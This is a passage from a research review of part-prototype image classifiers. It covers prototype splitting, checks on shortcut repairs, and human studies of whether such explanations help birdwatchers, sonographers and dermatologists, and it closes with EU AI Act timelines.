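Editing can also help with inconsistent prototypes, which match different parts in different pictures. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) introduced YoursProtoP, which lets a user split such a prototype in PIP-Net. The user sorts its best-matching patches into concept A, concept B and "something else". The program copies the prototype and trains one copy to match A and the other to match B, while the rest of the network stays fixed. It then refits the weights of the two copies.

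The researchers tested this with 54 people from Prolific, 18 each for birds, cars and pets. A program had already picked the ten prototypes in each dataset that seemed most mixed.

| | Birds | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes that users called inconsistent | 91.7% | 86.1% | 70.6% |
| Split prototypes that users rated more consistent | 88.3% | 84.2% | 80.4% |
| Agreement between users on how to sort the patches | 89% | 87% | 50% |
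| Average time in minutes and seconds | 6:09 | 9:45 | 7:58 |

When the program sorted the bird patches itself, 90% of a split prototype's patches showed its most common part, up from 84%, and the model's accuracy stayed at 84.3%. But on the artificial FunnyBirds dataset, accuracy fell with more splits.

A personalised model can still be useful to an independent auditor, because splitting a prototype changes the model's calculation as well as its display. Splitting can even make an audit easier. If a prototype responds to both bird bills and feeders, splitting it lets someone disable the feeder prototype and keep the bill prototype.

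Two users who sort the patches differently end up with different models, and an audit of one may not hold for the other. With the pets, users agreed on only half of the sorting. The people who requested a split also judged the result by eye, but patches that look alike can still match for a hidden reason, as they did in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment with compressed photographs. An auditor would therefore need the original model, a record of every edit and the results of the same tests before and after editing. The record would also help expose malicious edits, a risk that Bontempelli and colleagues raise for ProtoPDebug.

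### Checking that the repair worked

A shortcut can survive an edit if another prototype also responds to it, and a model can look repaired but fail on pictures from elsewhere. The experiments checked for these problems to different degrees:

| Experiment | Check for the same cue in other prototypes | Test pictures from other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Birds with coloured squares | Indirect, using pictures without squares | No |
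| Birds with natural backgrounds | New inspection after each correction | No |
| Chest X-rays | New inspection after each correction | Yes |
| Skin lesions | Charts pasted into malignant pictures | No |
| Hip X-rays | Partial, since half the pictures lost their scores | No |

Pasting the cue into pictures of the wrong class is the most convincing check for surviving shortcuts, because it measures the whole model's response and doesn't depend on anyone recognising the cue in a prototype. However, it only works for a cue that someone has already identified. A test on pictures from another hospital can reveal faults that nobody has thought of, but developers can't work out what is wrong from the score alone.

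None of these experiments separately tested a cue that isn't located in any one part of the image. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients with a portable machine that produces slightly brighter images. A prototype of an ordinary rib could then match brighter images more strongly and add points for "pneumonia". A radiologist who inspected the prototype would see only a rib. Even if she disabled it, prototypes of the heart or collarbone could respond to the brightness in the same way.

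An auditor can test whether a model relies on brightness, without looking at any prototypes, by making the same X-ray brighter or darker and recording how the scores change. If they change too much, the developers have no single prototype to disable and would have to retrain the model on images whose brightness varies independently of the diagnosis, much as Hoffmann and colleagues did with compression.

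## What lay people understood and wanted from part-based explanations

Birdwatchers and patients usually can't alter a picture and rerun the model, so they depend on what they see on the screen. Few researchers have tested whether these people find a matched bill or a named arch easy to understand and use, as designers of part-based models expect.

### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

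Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database. Only 253 had a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback" in the title or abstract. The researchers read these 253 and found that 128 had tested their method on people, 109 hadn't, and 16 were off topic. The 128 are 0.7% of all the papers found. A news item from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, gives the number as 126.

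The true share is probably higher, because the search didn't look for "user study" or "participants". An earlier survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which Suh and colleagues cite, found that one in five had evaluated its method with users. Still, most researchers who call a method explainable don't seem to have tested it with people. Some of the 109 papers justified the lack of testing by saying that their model was explainable by design, which is also the usual claim for part-based models.

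Many of the 128 tests were weak. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part, and in many papers participants only answered a question like "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?"

People's saying they like an explanation doesn't show that they understand it or that it improves their decisions. If a screen outlines a woodpecker's bill and matches it to a downy woodpecker's, a volunteer may enjoy using it and understand it well enough to predict that the model will answer "downy". But if the bird is a hairy woodpecker and she accepts the label, the explanation hasn't helped her identify it. A cluttered screen might annoy her but still make her check the bill again.

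### What users of a bird app wanted

For *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022) held hour-long interviews with 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. They chose people with different levels of knowledge about birds and AI, from beginners to bird experts and people who work with AI every day. Nearly all used the app at least once a week.

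Each participant saw three real identifications by Merlin. One was correct, one was a mistake an experienced birdwatcher might make, and one was a mistake no person would make. The researchers had no access to Merlin's model, so they made up four explanations for each identification: a heat map, a set of similar training photographs, a list of concepts such as "long beak" with a number for each, and a set of prototypes matched to boxed parts of the bird.

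Fourteen of the 20 participants named the prototypes as their favourite. They said that birdwatchers think about birds and teach each other in much the same way, and they liked seeing each part in their own photograph. The concepts were also popular because they divided the bird into parts. But several participants found the features too general, and some found the numbers confusing or overwhelming, including one who asked whether 1.7 was good.

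Participants had mixed opinions of the heat maps. A common complaint was that the maps just highlighted the whole bird, and some participants wanted to know why a highlighted region mattered. Most found the similar photographs easy to understand, but many said the photographs didn't show which features the app had used.

Some participants also found the prototypes cluttered, or couldn't tell what a box was meant to show. Others were bored by matches between feet, which distinguish very few species. One suggested adding a description in words. The mock-ups in *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) do something similar by showing the name of the nearest part of the bird when the user points at a prototype.

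Fourteen participants also wanted to use explanations to learn to identify birds themselves, while seven wanted help deciding when to trust the app. Four hoped to learn how to take photographs that the app could identify more easily. Three, all with a strong background in AI, wanted to send corrections to the developers. One of them imagined tapping a box to report that it didn't show part of the bird, which is similar to what ProtoPDebug's users do when they mark a patch as background.

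The counts come from answers to open questions, so they reflect what came to mind and can't support a precise ranking. The study also measured only what people liked and intended to do. No participant had to decide whether an identification was right, and the explanations had no connection to Merlin's calculation. Two participants noticed this and asked whether such explanations would show how the app really worked or come from a separate program.

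People who want to learn from an explanation are especially vulnerable to a bad one. One participant warned that a convincing explanation of a wrong identification would be "detrimental" to learners, who might remember the wrong features. Another thought it could make users more certain that the wrong identification was correct.

### Believing explanations of wrong labels

Earlier experiments gave some support to this worry. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, recruited 950 people through Mechanical Turk for 19 studies of 50 people each. They tested four methods on bird classification: Grad-CAM, ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and BagNet, which adds up evidence from small regions of a picture and displays it as a heat map. The researchers hid the species names so that participants had to judge from the explanations.

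In the agreement task, participants saw a photograph with one prediction and its explanation, and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible species and picked the species they thought was correct. Guessing would be right 50% of the time in the first task and 25% in the second.

The researchers simplified the part-based explanations after trying them out. Participants saw ProtoPNet's matched patches without the similarity scores and weights. For ProtoTree, they saw the path through the tree up to the last two branching points and made those two decisions themselves, which led to one of four species. The table shows the results for birds, and its last column covers only pictures the model had classified correctly.

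| Model or method | Correct predictions people believed | Wrong predictions people believed | Correct choice among four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. ProtoPNet did best on this measure, but if half its predictions were wrong, people who judged them at the same rates as the participants would be right only about 60% of the time. ProtoTree's explanations made almost no difference to whether people believed a right or a wrong prediction. Participants correctly answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple practice tree, so an inability to follow decision trees doesn't explain this result.

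Kim and colleagues attribute the results to confirmation bias, the tendency to see evidence as supporting what one already believes. That is plausible, but the experiment had no comparison group without explanations, because the species names were hidden and that group would have had no basis for judging. The experiment therefore can't separate belief that came from the explanations from a general willingness to trust a computer.

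Grad-CAM's 71.2% in the last column is higher than ProtoPNet's 54.5%, but when the model was wrong, only 26.4% of participants' choices with Grad-CAM were correct, about the same as guessing. In 53.6% of cases, they could still tell which species the model had chosen. They understood something about the model's behaviour, as some people did after studying heat maps of huskies and wolves, but it didn't help them find the right species. The researchers report no corresponding figures for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree when those models were wrong.

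The participants still wanted explanations. On average, they said that a model without explanations would have to be 6.2% more accurate before they would choose it for identifying birds, and 10.9% more accurate for self-driving cars. They rated their understanding at 3.8 after the task, on a scale where 4 meant "good", but at 3.5 once they had seen their scores. An auditor therefore shouldn't accept users' own ratings as evidence that they understand a model.

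### Whether people see the same similarities

A ProtoPNet explanation depends on people being able to see why two patches match. Hoffmann and colleagues had shown that tiny changes to a picture could break the link between the similarity people see and the similarity the model computes. In HIVE, Kim and colleagues asked people to rate how similar the matched patches were in ordinary photographs and compared the ratings with the model's scores.

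For ProtoTree, people's ratings were almost uncorrelated with the model's (0.06). The comparison for ProtoPNet used ranks and also found no statistically significant agreement. But a ProtoPNet explanation has only ten prototypes to rank, so such a test could easily miss a moderate relationship.

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, thought that HIVE had tested too few models and that people would interpret its rating scales differently. In their experiments on Mechanical Turk, they replaced ProtoPNet's misleading rectangles with the outline of the most active area and asked people to choose between pairs of explanations. They tested six part-prototype networks on birds, cars and a set of cats, dogs and similar animals.

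In the first experiment, people compared prototypes from two models and chose the one that better showed a relevant, identifying part. In the second, they chose the model whose prototype looked more like the region it had matched in a new picture. In the third, they saw a picture with its ten strongest prototypes and predicted the model's label.

Asking people to choose between two options can rank models but can't show whether any of them is good. ProtoPNet came second for similarity because people preferred its matches in 64% of comparisons. When the researchers repeated the experiment and allowed the answers "both" and "none", people accepted only 40% of its matches as similar. The table gives the results with those extra answers for the first two experiments.

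| Model | Prototype shows a relevant part | Prototype resembles its match | People predicted the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

The rankings depend heavily on what people are asked. They approved of nearly nine in ten of ProtoTree's prototypes but saw a resemblance in only about a third of its matches, so a developer who showed users only the prototypes would get far too favourable an impression.

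The high scores in the first column also have limited meaning. Participants were instructed to imagine someone saying that a picture shows "a bird" or "a car" because of the marked part. A head can easily score well on this test even if it doesn't help to distinguish a downy woodpecker from a hairy one. Nor does a high score show that the network used the head.

No model did well on similarity. Some pairs may have looked different because the similarity map put the outline in the wrong place, but Davoodi and colleagues give another reason. A network can classify a picture correctly if the picture is closer to the right class's prototypes than to the others, even if it is far from all of them. For example, if the squared distances to two prototypes are 8 and 10, the network chooses the first one's class, although neither prototype is a good match. When they trained TesNet with one prototype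 for each of seven kinds of animal, it was about 88% accurate, but its prototypes looked very little like the regions they matched.

### Predicting a label by counting votes

People correctly predicted 96% of ProtoPNet's labels but saw a resemblance in only 40% of its matches. The design of the third experiment explains this apparent contradiction.

Each prototype came with a number for its class and a percentage for the strength of its match. If seven of the ten prototypes for a photograph belong to class 12, including the three strongest, a participant can answer "12" without looking at the bird. The experiment therefore shows that people can follow ProtoPNet's final sum, which is useful, but it provides little evidence about whether they understand the comparisons behind the numbers.

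ProtoPool shares prototypes between classes, so each one came with three class numbers, and people correctly predicted fewer than half of the model's labels. Even that figure makes the explanations look better than they are, because Davoodi and colleagues included only pictures that the model would have given the same label using its ten strongest prototypes alone. For ProtoPool, only 12% of bird pictures met this condition, and even with 100 of its 202 prototypes, only 39% of the labels stayed the same. A list of ten prototypes would therefore be a seriously incomplete explanation for most of its decisions.

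### Accepting or rejecting a label

Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, measured decisions more directly. They built two classifiers, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, that compare regions of a new picture with regions of the training pictures:

1. The classifier finds the 50 training pictures that are most similar overall.
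2. It ranks these again by the similarity of the five most important pairs of matching patches.
3. It chooses the most common class among the top 20.

The screen shows up to five training pictures from the chosen class, with boxes around the matching patches. The patches have no names and can fall on the background, so they aren't always parts a person would recognise. When the researchers made CHM-Corr use five standard bird parts instead, its accuracy on birds fell from 83.3% to 81.5%.

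The researchers recruited 715 people, who each judged 30 labels as right or wrong, and kept the results of 709. They selected equal numbers of right and wrong labels. Participants saw the label, the model's confidence and a few typical pictures of the class, and most groups also saw an explanation. The table shows the percentage of labels that participants judged correctly.

| Explanation shown | Birds | Everyday objects and animals |
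|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5% | 81.6% |
| Similar pictures, without matched patches | 64.8% | 75.8% |
| Matched patches from EMD-Corr | 67.6% | 78.9% |
| Matched patches from CHM-Corr | 69.7% | 77.2% |

Matched patches helped with birds, but for everyday pictures the group without explanations did best. People probably need less help to see whether a picture shows a toaster. The groups also judged different pictures, because each classifier made different mistakes, so part of the gap may not come from the explanations.

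A cleaner comparison tested CHM-Corr's explanations with and without the boxes. For birds, accuracy was 69.7% with the boxes and 65.7% without them. For everyday pictures, the boxes made no clear difference.

On the bird images, participants who saw no explanation rejected 41.2% of the wrong labels. Those who saw similar whole pictures rejected only 33.2%, which suggests that the pictures persuaded some of them to accept a mistake. Those who saw CHM-Corr's matched patches rejected 53.5%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the patches let people see when the evidence was weak, such as a match on the background, whereas the whole pictures looked convincing even when the label was wrong.

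But matched patches also made people more suspicious of correct labels. They accepted 86.0% of these with CHM-Corr, compared with 89.9% without an explanation. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the classifier is wrong. In the experiment, half of the labels were wrong, so catching more mistakes outweighed the extra false alarms. Suppose instead that only 15 of every 100 labels were wrong and people behaved in the same way:

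$$0.85 \times 86.0\% + 0.15 \times 53.5\% \approx 81\% \qquad 0.85 \times 89.9\% + 0.15 \times 41.2\% \approx 83\%$$

If 85% of the labels were correct, people with matched patches would judge about 81% of them correctly, compared with 83% without an explanation and 85% if they accepted every label. At these rates, the patches would help only if roughly a quarter or more of the labels were wrong. People might behave differently if mistakes were rarer, but an experiment with so many mistakes can't show that an explanation would help users of an accurate classifier.

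Nguyen and colleagues also calculated the accuracy of a team in which the classifier's most confident labels stand and people judge the rest. With everyday pictures, the team was on average 2.1 points more accurate than the classifier alone, and the gain was about as large without explanations. The average gain with birds was only 0.02 points. The CHM-Corr team gained 0.8 points with birds and reached 86.3%, but the team using the ordinary network without explanations reached 87.5%.

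### Confidence and accuracy in newer studies

Some recent research still evaluates explanations by how they look. *ProDG* (2026), which generates pictures of prototypes, asked people to rate their visual similarity and to choose which of several explanations fitted a picture, but people can do both tasks well and still accept a wrong label.

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) uses a task closer to practical decision support. Participants study three photographs each of Le Conte's and Savannah sparrows. They then classify ten new birds, with a classifier's answer shown below each picture, and rate their confidence. Because participants give their own answers, researchers can measure whether they rely on the classifier appropriately, as well as how confident they are. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviews such measures and lists over-reliance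 and under-reliance separately from accuracy.

Studies also need to measure confidence separately from accuracy. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) had 27 people solve visual puzzles, showing them an AI system's answer first and then its explanation. Seeing the answer improved people's accuracy but not their confidence. The explanation then made them more confident, with no further gain in accuracy. If the researchers had shown both together, they might have credited the explanation with an improvement that came from the answer.

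*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared showing people an AI system's predictions alone with showing them predictions plus explanations written by a language model. People followed the system more often when they saw explanations, but much of the increase came from cases where the system was wrong, and their accuracy hardly changed. The predictions-only condition provides the control group that HIVE lacked, and the results suggest that an explanation can itself make people more willing to follow a mistake. These explanations were fluent text rather than matched parts, so the size of the effect may differ when a screen outlines a bird's bill.

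## What clinicians did with explanations in ultrasound and melanoma diagnosis

A clinician can compare a highlighted patch of skin or skull with what she learned in training, so she may notice more easily than a lay person when an explanation makes no sense. Few researchers have built medical systems that could test this with part-based explanations. Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, reviewed 371 studies of radiological images and found only seven that used methods based on concepts, prototypes or causes.

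Two experiments, one with ultrasound and one with skin lesions, gave clinicians explanations of this kind. Both also measured how clinicians performed with the model's prediction alone, so the effect of the explanation can be separated from the effect of the prediction.

### Estimating a fetus's age from one image

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. Sonographers normally measure the head and look up the result on a growth chart. Here they had to judge by eye, which they are not trained to do.

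The model was an adapted ProtoPNet. It divided the period from 13 to 42 weeks into 13 age ranges, most of them about two weeks long, and chose one by comparing the image with 65 prototypes. The researchers changed the original design in two ways that affected what the clinicians saw:

- They removed small weights, so that four prototypes accounted for 80% of the model's reasoning on average instead of 42%. The remaining fifth was still missing from a display of four prototypes.
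- They let each prototype count towards several age ranges, because neighbouring ages share many features.

Each clinician judged 65 images in three stages, at least a day apart. They worked alone in the first stage and saw the model's age range in the second. In the third they also saw heat maps and the matching patches from training images.

| | No help | Prediction | Prediction and explanation |
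|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Estimates within the model's age range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Confidence in own estimate, from 1 to 5 | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

Seeing the model's prediction reduced the clinicians' average error by about a third. Seeing the explanation as well reduced it by a further 1.4 days, which could easily be due to chance. The clinicians also saw the explanations last, so practice may account for some of the 1.4 days. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better, on average, by copying its prediction every time.

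### Ten clinicians, ten reactions

The average change was small, but some individual changes were large. Six clinicians became more accurate with the explanations, by up to 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days. A 95% confidence interval for the average effect, calculated from these ten changes, runs from about 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. Ten people are therefore too few to show whether the explanations helped.

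One clinician said that seeing which parts of the image the model used had improved their trust and understanding. Their agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, and their error fell by 7.1 days. Another lost interest in the model's predictions and stopped revealing them. This clinician's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. Because the model was much more accurate than most of the clinicians, an explanation could help by persuading a clinician to follow the model, whether or not they understood the explanation.

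Some of the complaints fit what other researchers have found about ProtoPNet. One clinician said the boxes often had nothing to do with the test image, and fell sometimes on the back of the skull and sometimes on the front. Either misplaced rectangles or inconsistent prototypes could give this impression. Another couldn't understand why some explanations referred to pregnancies of a completely different age, which may result from letting prototypes count towards several ranges. A third wanted no explanation if the algorithm had been proven accurate, which is close to London's argument about drugs.

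The clinicians who called the explanations helpful were mostly the ones whose estimates improved. Nicolson and colleagues take this as a sign that people could tell when the explanations were helping them. But the clinicians rated the explanations only after the last stage, and nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as age, experience or opinion of AI, predicted who would benefit, so a hospital couldn't use these results to decide which of its staff should see explanations.

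### When following the model is appropriate

Appropriate reliance is easy to count when a model's answer is either right or wrong. An estimate of age is almost never exactly right, so Nicolson and colleagues compare the model's error with the clinician's own. Let $p_1$ be the clinician's estimate without help, $p_2$ the estimate after seeing the model's output, $m$ the model's estimate and $y$ the true age. The clinician relied on the model if the estimate moved closer to the model's:

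$$|p_2-m|<|p_1-m|$$

Relying on it was justified if the model was closer to the truth than the clinician had been:

$$|m-y|<|p_1-y|$$

Reliance is appropriate if a clinician moves towards the model's estimate when it is better than their own, or does not move towards it when it is worse. Moving towards a worse estimate is over-reliance, and failing to move towards a better one is under-reliance.

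Suppose the true age is 30 weeks. A sonographer says 26, sees that the model says 29 and changes her answer to 28. She moved towards a better estimate, so her reliance was appropriate. A second measure, the weight of advice, records how far she moved:

$$\frac{p_1-p_2}{p_1-m}=\frac{26-28}{26-29}\approx 0.67$$

The average weight of advice was 0.65 with the prediction and 0.71 with the explanation. Appropriate reliance rose from 65.8% to 69.2% of images. Neither change was statistically significant. With explanations, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance.

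The definition covers the decision to move but not the accuracy of the clinician's final estimate, so it can give odd results. If the true age were 27 weeks and the sonographer moved from 26 to 27 because the model estimated 29, this would count as over-reliance, even though her final answer was right. The score also needs a benchmark, because someone who always moved towards the model's estimate without looking at the image would get a score equal to the share of images on which the model was better. With a model this accurate, that share could be large.

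The explanations did not increase trust. Average agreement with the statement "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.30 to 3.00 on a five-point scale, and agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.50 to 3.10, though either change could be due to chance. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the explanations didn't match the way sonographers think, which is in terms of measurements and anatomical landmarks. None of the ten participants had used heat maps to analyse images before.

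### A classifier trained on dermatologists' reasons

Dermatologists have names for many of the features that distinguish a melanoma from a nevus, an ordinary mole. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, trained a classifier to find these features. Fourteen dermatologists annotated 3,611 images of lesions whose diagnoses had been confirmed by biopsy. They knew each diagnosis, chose features from a fixed list to explain it, and outlined those features on the image. The list includes grey patterns, white lines and black dots at the edge of the lesion.

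The classifier learned to predict the features rather than the diagnosis. It outputs melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma features, and nevus otherwise. This is a concept bottleneck whose final step anyone can check by counting the features.

The names of the features therefore determine the diagnosis, but their locations come from Grad-CAM, a post-hoc method. To make its maps more useful, Chanda and colleagues penalised the network during training when the map for a feature differed from the dermatologists' outline. If both are treated as plain areas, $A$ for the map and $H$ for the outline, the penalty is

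$$1-\frac{2\,|A\cap H|}{|A|+|H|}$$

where $A\cap H$ is the area they share. If the map covers 50 cells, the outline covers 30 and they share 20, the penalty is 1 − 40/80, or 0.5.

This training complicates an audit. Grad-CAM's maps were 35.9 times as strong inside the lesion as outside it for Chanda and colleagues' network, compared with 4.1 times for an ordinary network. They conclude that the ordinary network had learned more false associations. They may be right, but some of the difference arose because their own network was trained to produce maps inside the outlines. In a more direct test, they scrambled the highlighted pixels, measured how much the output changed, and concluded that the explanations were faithful. Another direct test would be to paste colour charts into the images, as Nauta and colleagues did for PIP-Net.

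On 200 test images, the classifier had a balanced accuracy of 81%, compared with 80% for the ordinary network. Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentage of melanomas and the percentage of nevi classified correctly. The test set is too small to show which network was better, but there is no sign that using named features reduced accuracy much.

The classifier also learned one annotator's habits. The list of nevus features included "melanoma simulator", a harmless lesion that looks like a melanoma. One dermatologist chose it for most of the nevi, and it became the classifier's most common reason for calling a lesion a nevus. The term nearly restates the diagnosis and doesn't name a part that anyone can point to. Many of the clinicians who later used the system disagreed with this reason.

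Even experts often disagreed about which features an image showed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the features that two clinicians chose for the same lesion had an average overlap of 0.28, compared with 0.27 for a clinician and the classifier. Chanda and colleagues call this strong alignment, and the classifier agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other. But a dermatologist would often choose different features from the ones the classifier names.

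### Confidence, trust and wrong predictions

In the experiment, 116 clinicians each diagnosed 15 images, about half of them melanomas, in three phases at least two weeks apart. The explanations named the features and outlined them on the lesion. The unaided accuracy figure comes from the 109 clinicians who had judged the same images in the first phase.

| | No help | Prediction | Prediction and explanation |
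|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the classifier | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the classifier was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in own diagnosis, from 1 to 10 | – | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Trust in the classifier's decision, from 1 to 10 | – | 6.7 | 7.0 |

As with the ultrasound images, most of the improvement came from the prediction. The explanation added 0.9 percentage points to accuracy, or roughly one more correct diagnosis for every seven clinicians, and this difference was not significant. Accuracy rose for 52 clinicians, fell for 34 and stayed the same for 30. Clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy (examining skin through a magnifying instrument) tended to gain slightly more from the explanations.

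Unlike the sonographers, these clinicians reported more trust. Chanda and colleagues put the increase at 17.5% for trust and 12.3% for confidence, but the averages in the table rose by only about 3.5%. The larger figures probably come from averaging the percentage change for each image. If one rating goes from 2 to 4 and another from 4 to 2, the changes of +100% and −50% average +25%, although the average rating hasn't changed.

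Part of this trust seems to have come from familiarity. When a clinician and the classifier both diagnosed melanoma, trust was somewhat higher if they had also chosen similar features (a correlation of 0.23). The explanations also told clinicians whether the evidence for a feature was strong or weak, but this made no difference to their trust, which averaged 6.95 for strong evidence and 6.96 for weak.

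Chanda and colleagues see higher trust as a reason to expect clinics to adopt such systems. But higher trust is good for patients only if clinicians still catch the classifier's errors. Clinicians agreed with 63.0% of its wrong predictions before they saw explanations and 67.9% afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for this change runs from a fall of 1.2 percentage points to a rise of 10.9, so the explanations may have had no effect on over-reliance or may have made it considerably worse. Although 116 clinicians is a large group for this kind of study, each saw only a few wrong predictions.

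### Eye tracking and a different classifier

A follow-up by Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, did find a significant improvement. The 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images each, first with the prediction alone and at least two weeks later with an explanation as well. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a gain of less than half an image per person. It improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and didn't change for 22. The explanations again came last, and there was no stage without AI to show how much the prediction itself helped.

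The researchers also tracked the dermatologists' eyes, using webcams for most and a dedicated device for the rest. They counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot:

| | Prediction | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist agreed with the classifier | 14.2 | 16.7 |
| Dermatologist disagreed | 19.6 | 22.7 |

Dermatologists looked longer at a case when they disagreed with the classifier, which suggests that they didn't dismiss its answer without thinking. They also looked more when given explanations, but this is harder to interpret because there was more on the screen to look at. For images that the classifier got wrong, Chanda and colleagues found no significant difference between the phases with and without explanations, so there is no clear sign that explanations made dermatologists look harder at the cases where it mattered most.

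The classifier had also changed since the 2024 version, which derived the diagnosis from the features. The new version computes the two separately from the same internal vector. This let the researchers train it on unannotated images, and its balanced accuracy on the main test set was 86.5%. But an auditor can no longer get the diagnosis by counting the features. The screen could show "melanoma" beside a feature that had no influence on that answer, much as Hendricks and colleagues' sentences could mention a grebe's red eye even if it had not influenced the classification.

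The clearest benefit in these experiments came from the classifier that is harder to audit. The new design may not be the reason, because Chanda and colleagues point out that the dermatologists also had fewer questions to answer than in 2024 and saw only the explanation the classifier was most confident about. The result is good evidence that pointing out a named feature can help a dermatologist, but this benefit doesn't depend on the classifier having used that feature.

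### Annotations on brain scans

The same distinction applies to a larger study of brain scans. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) asked 125 radiologists, other doctors and medical trainees to look for bleeding in 50 head scans. Participants judged each scan three times in separate sessions: without AI, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction and annotations on the scan. Yesil (2026) says in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* that the published version appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health*.

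According to the 2024 abstract, the annotations reduced under-reliance and improved accuracy and confidence, especially in difficult cases with a bleed. The order of the sessions was randomised, so practice is less likely to explain these results than those of the other experiments. Novices in particular found the annotations more useful than the prediction alone.

Gaube and colleagues call the annotated condition explainable AI, but the abstract describes it only as a prediction with annotations, which doesn't establish that the prediction depended on the marked regions. A separate program or a radiologist could draw an equally helpful outline around a bleed. The study therefore supports showing doctors where to look, but doesn't establish whether an explanation based on the model's own evidence would also help.

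### Ignoring good advice and following bad advice

Gaube and colleagues also found that ignoring correct advice did more harm than following incorrect advice. Other research suggests that clinicians often give a model too little weight:

- Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists underweighted them.
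- *Calibrating Reliance*, a 2026 study of more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, found that advice from AI raised accuracy by two percentage points. Disuse of the advice was a bigger problem than misuse, and appropriate reliance was well below 50%.

If under-reliance is the main problem, an explanation that increases trust could be useful even if it tells the clinician little about the model. But trust can do serious harm when the advice is wrong, as shown by an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*. They showed 27 radiologists mammograms with category suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct category for 82.3% of the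 mammograms when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

Those radiologists saw no explanations, and it is unclear whether explanations would have protected them. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes an experiment, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, that suggests they might not have. Clinicians did best, and resisted wrong advice more, when they saw only the prediction. They also relied more on the AI if they saw an explanation before forming their own opinion, so it may be safer to ask for a first diagnosis before showing the explanation.

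Average accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose a classifier is right about 90 of 100 skin lesions. A dermatologist follows 80% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones, so she gets 79 lesions right. With explanations, she follows 90% and 60% instead and gets 85 right, but she accepts six of the classifier's ten mistakes rather than three. Her patients may be worse off if the three additional mistakes are missed melanomas and the nine additional correct answers only spare people the removal of a harmless mole.

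## What European law asks of an explanation

A hospital can't tell whether explanations have made its dermatologists more careful or only more trusting unless somebody checks. Some of this checking is becoming a legal duty in the European Union. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, lists what companies must document, record and explain about certain systems. Its requirements don't depend on the kind of model, so they can be used to judge how much of an audit an explanation by parts could supply.

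### Which image classifiers the Act covers, and when

The duties apply to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. An image classifier can be high-risk because it falls under one of the product laws listed in Annex I, such as the EU's rules on medical devices. A diagnostic classifier is normally high-risk if those rules require an outside body to assess it. A classifier can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III. The European Commission's guide to *Biometrics* gives face recognition as an example. An app that names woodpeckers or architectural styles falls under neither annex.

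In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify which duties it will limit for products already covered by laws that protect people equally well, so the rules for medical devices may still change.

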